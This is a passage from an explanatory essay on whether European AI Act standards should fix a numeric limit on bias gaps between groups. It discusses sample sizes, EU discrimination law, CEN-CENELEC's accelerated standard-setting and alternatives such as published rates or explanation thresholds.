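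The limit would also need a minimum sample size. If a model has a true positive rate of 80% in two groups, and a tester checks 100 real positives from each, the measured gap will exceed five percentage points about a third of the time. With 2,000 from each group, that would almost never happen.

EU discrimination law doesn't use fixed percentages either. An employer may justify a practice that disadvantages one group if the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. A small gap can therefore be illegal if the employer could easily have avoided it, and a larger one can be lawful. Following a bias standard wouldn't excuse a company from discrimination law, but a presumption of conformity with the AI Act could make a gap just under the standard's limit look officially approved.

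The way Europe is writing these standards adds to the concern about legitimacy. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes measures from October 2025 under which a small group of experts finishes six delayed drafts. If the public consultation on a draft is favourable, the organisations skip the final vote and deal with any comments in the next edition. A limit for bias could therefore gain legal force before anyone acted on a charity's objection to it. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness about how organisations develop these standards.

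The case against one limit for every system is stronger, but a standard can still provide much of the comparability without one. A committee can standardise the measurement without deciding how much inequality is acceptable. It could require every provider to publish each group's true and false positive rates, with confidence intervals and the number of people tested. Legislators or regulators, who answer to voters and courts, could then set limits for particular uses, such as lending.

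Until standards committees set limits, companies will go on choosing their own. A committee could reduce that problem by setting a figure above which a provider must explain its result, rather than fail the test. A provider whose hiring tool had a gap between groups of more than five points would have to publish the reason and the alternatives it had tried. The choice of five would still be partly political, but if it proved too strict, the result would be some unnecessary paperwork rather than a ban on a useful product.
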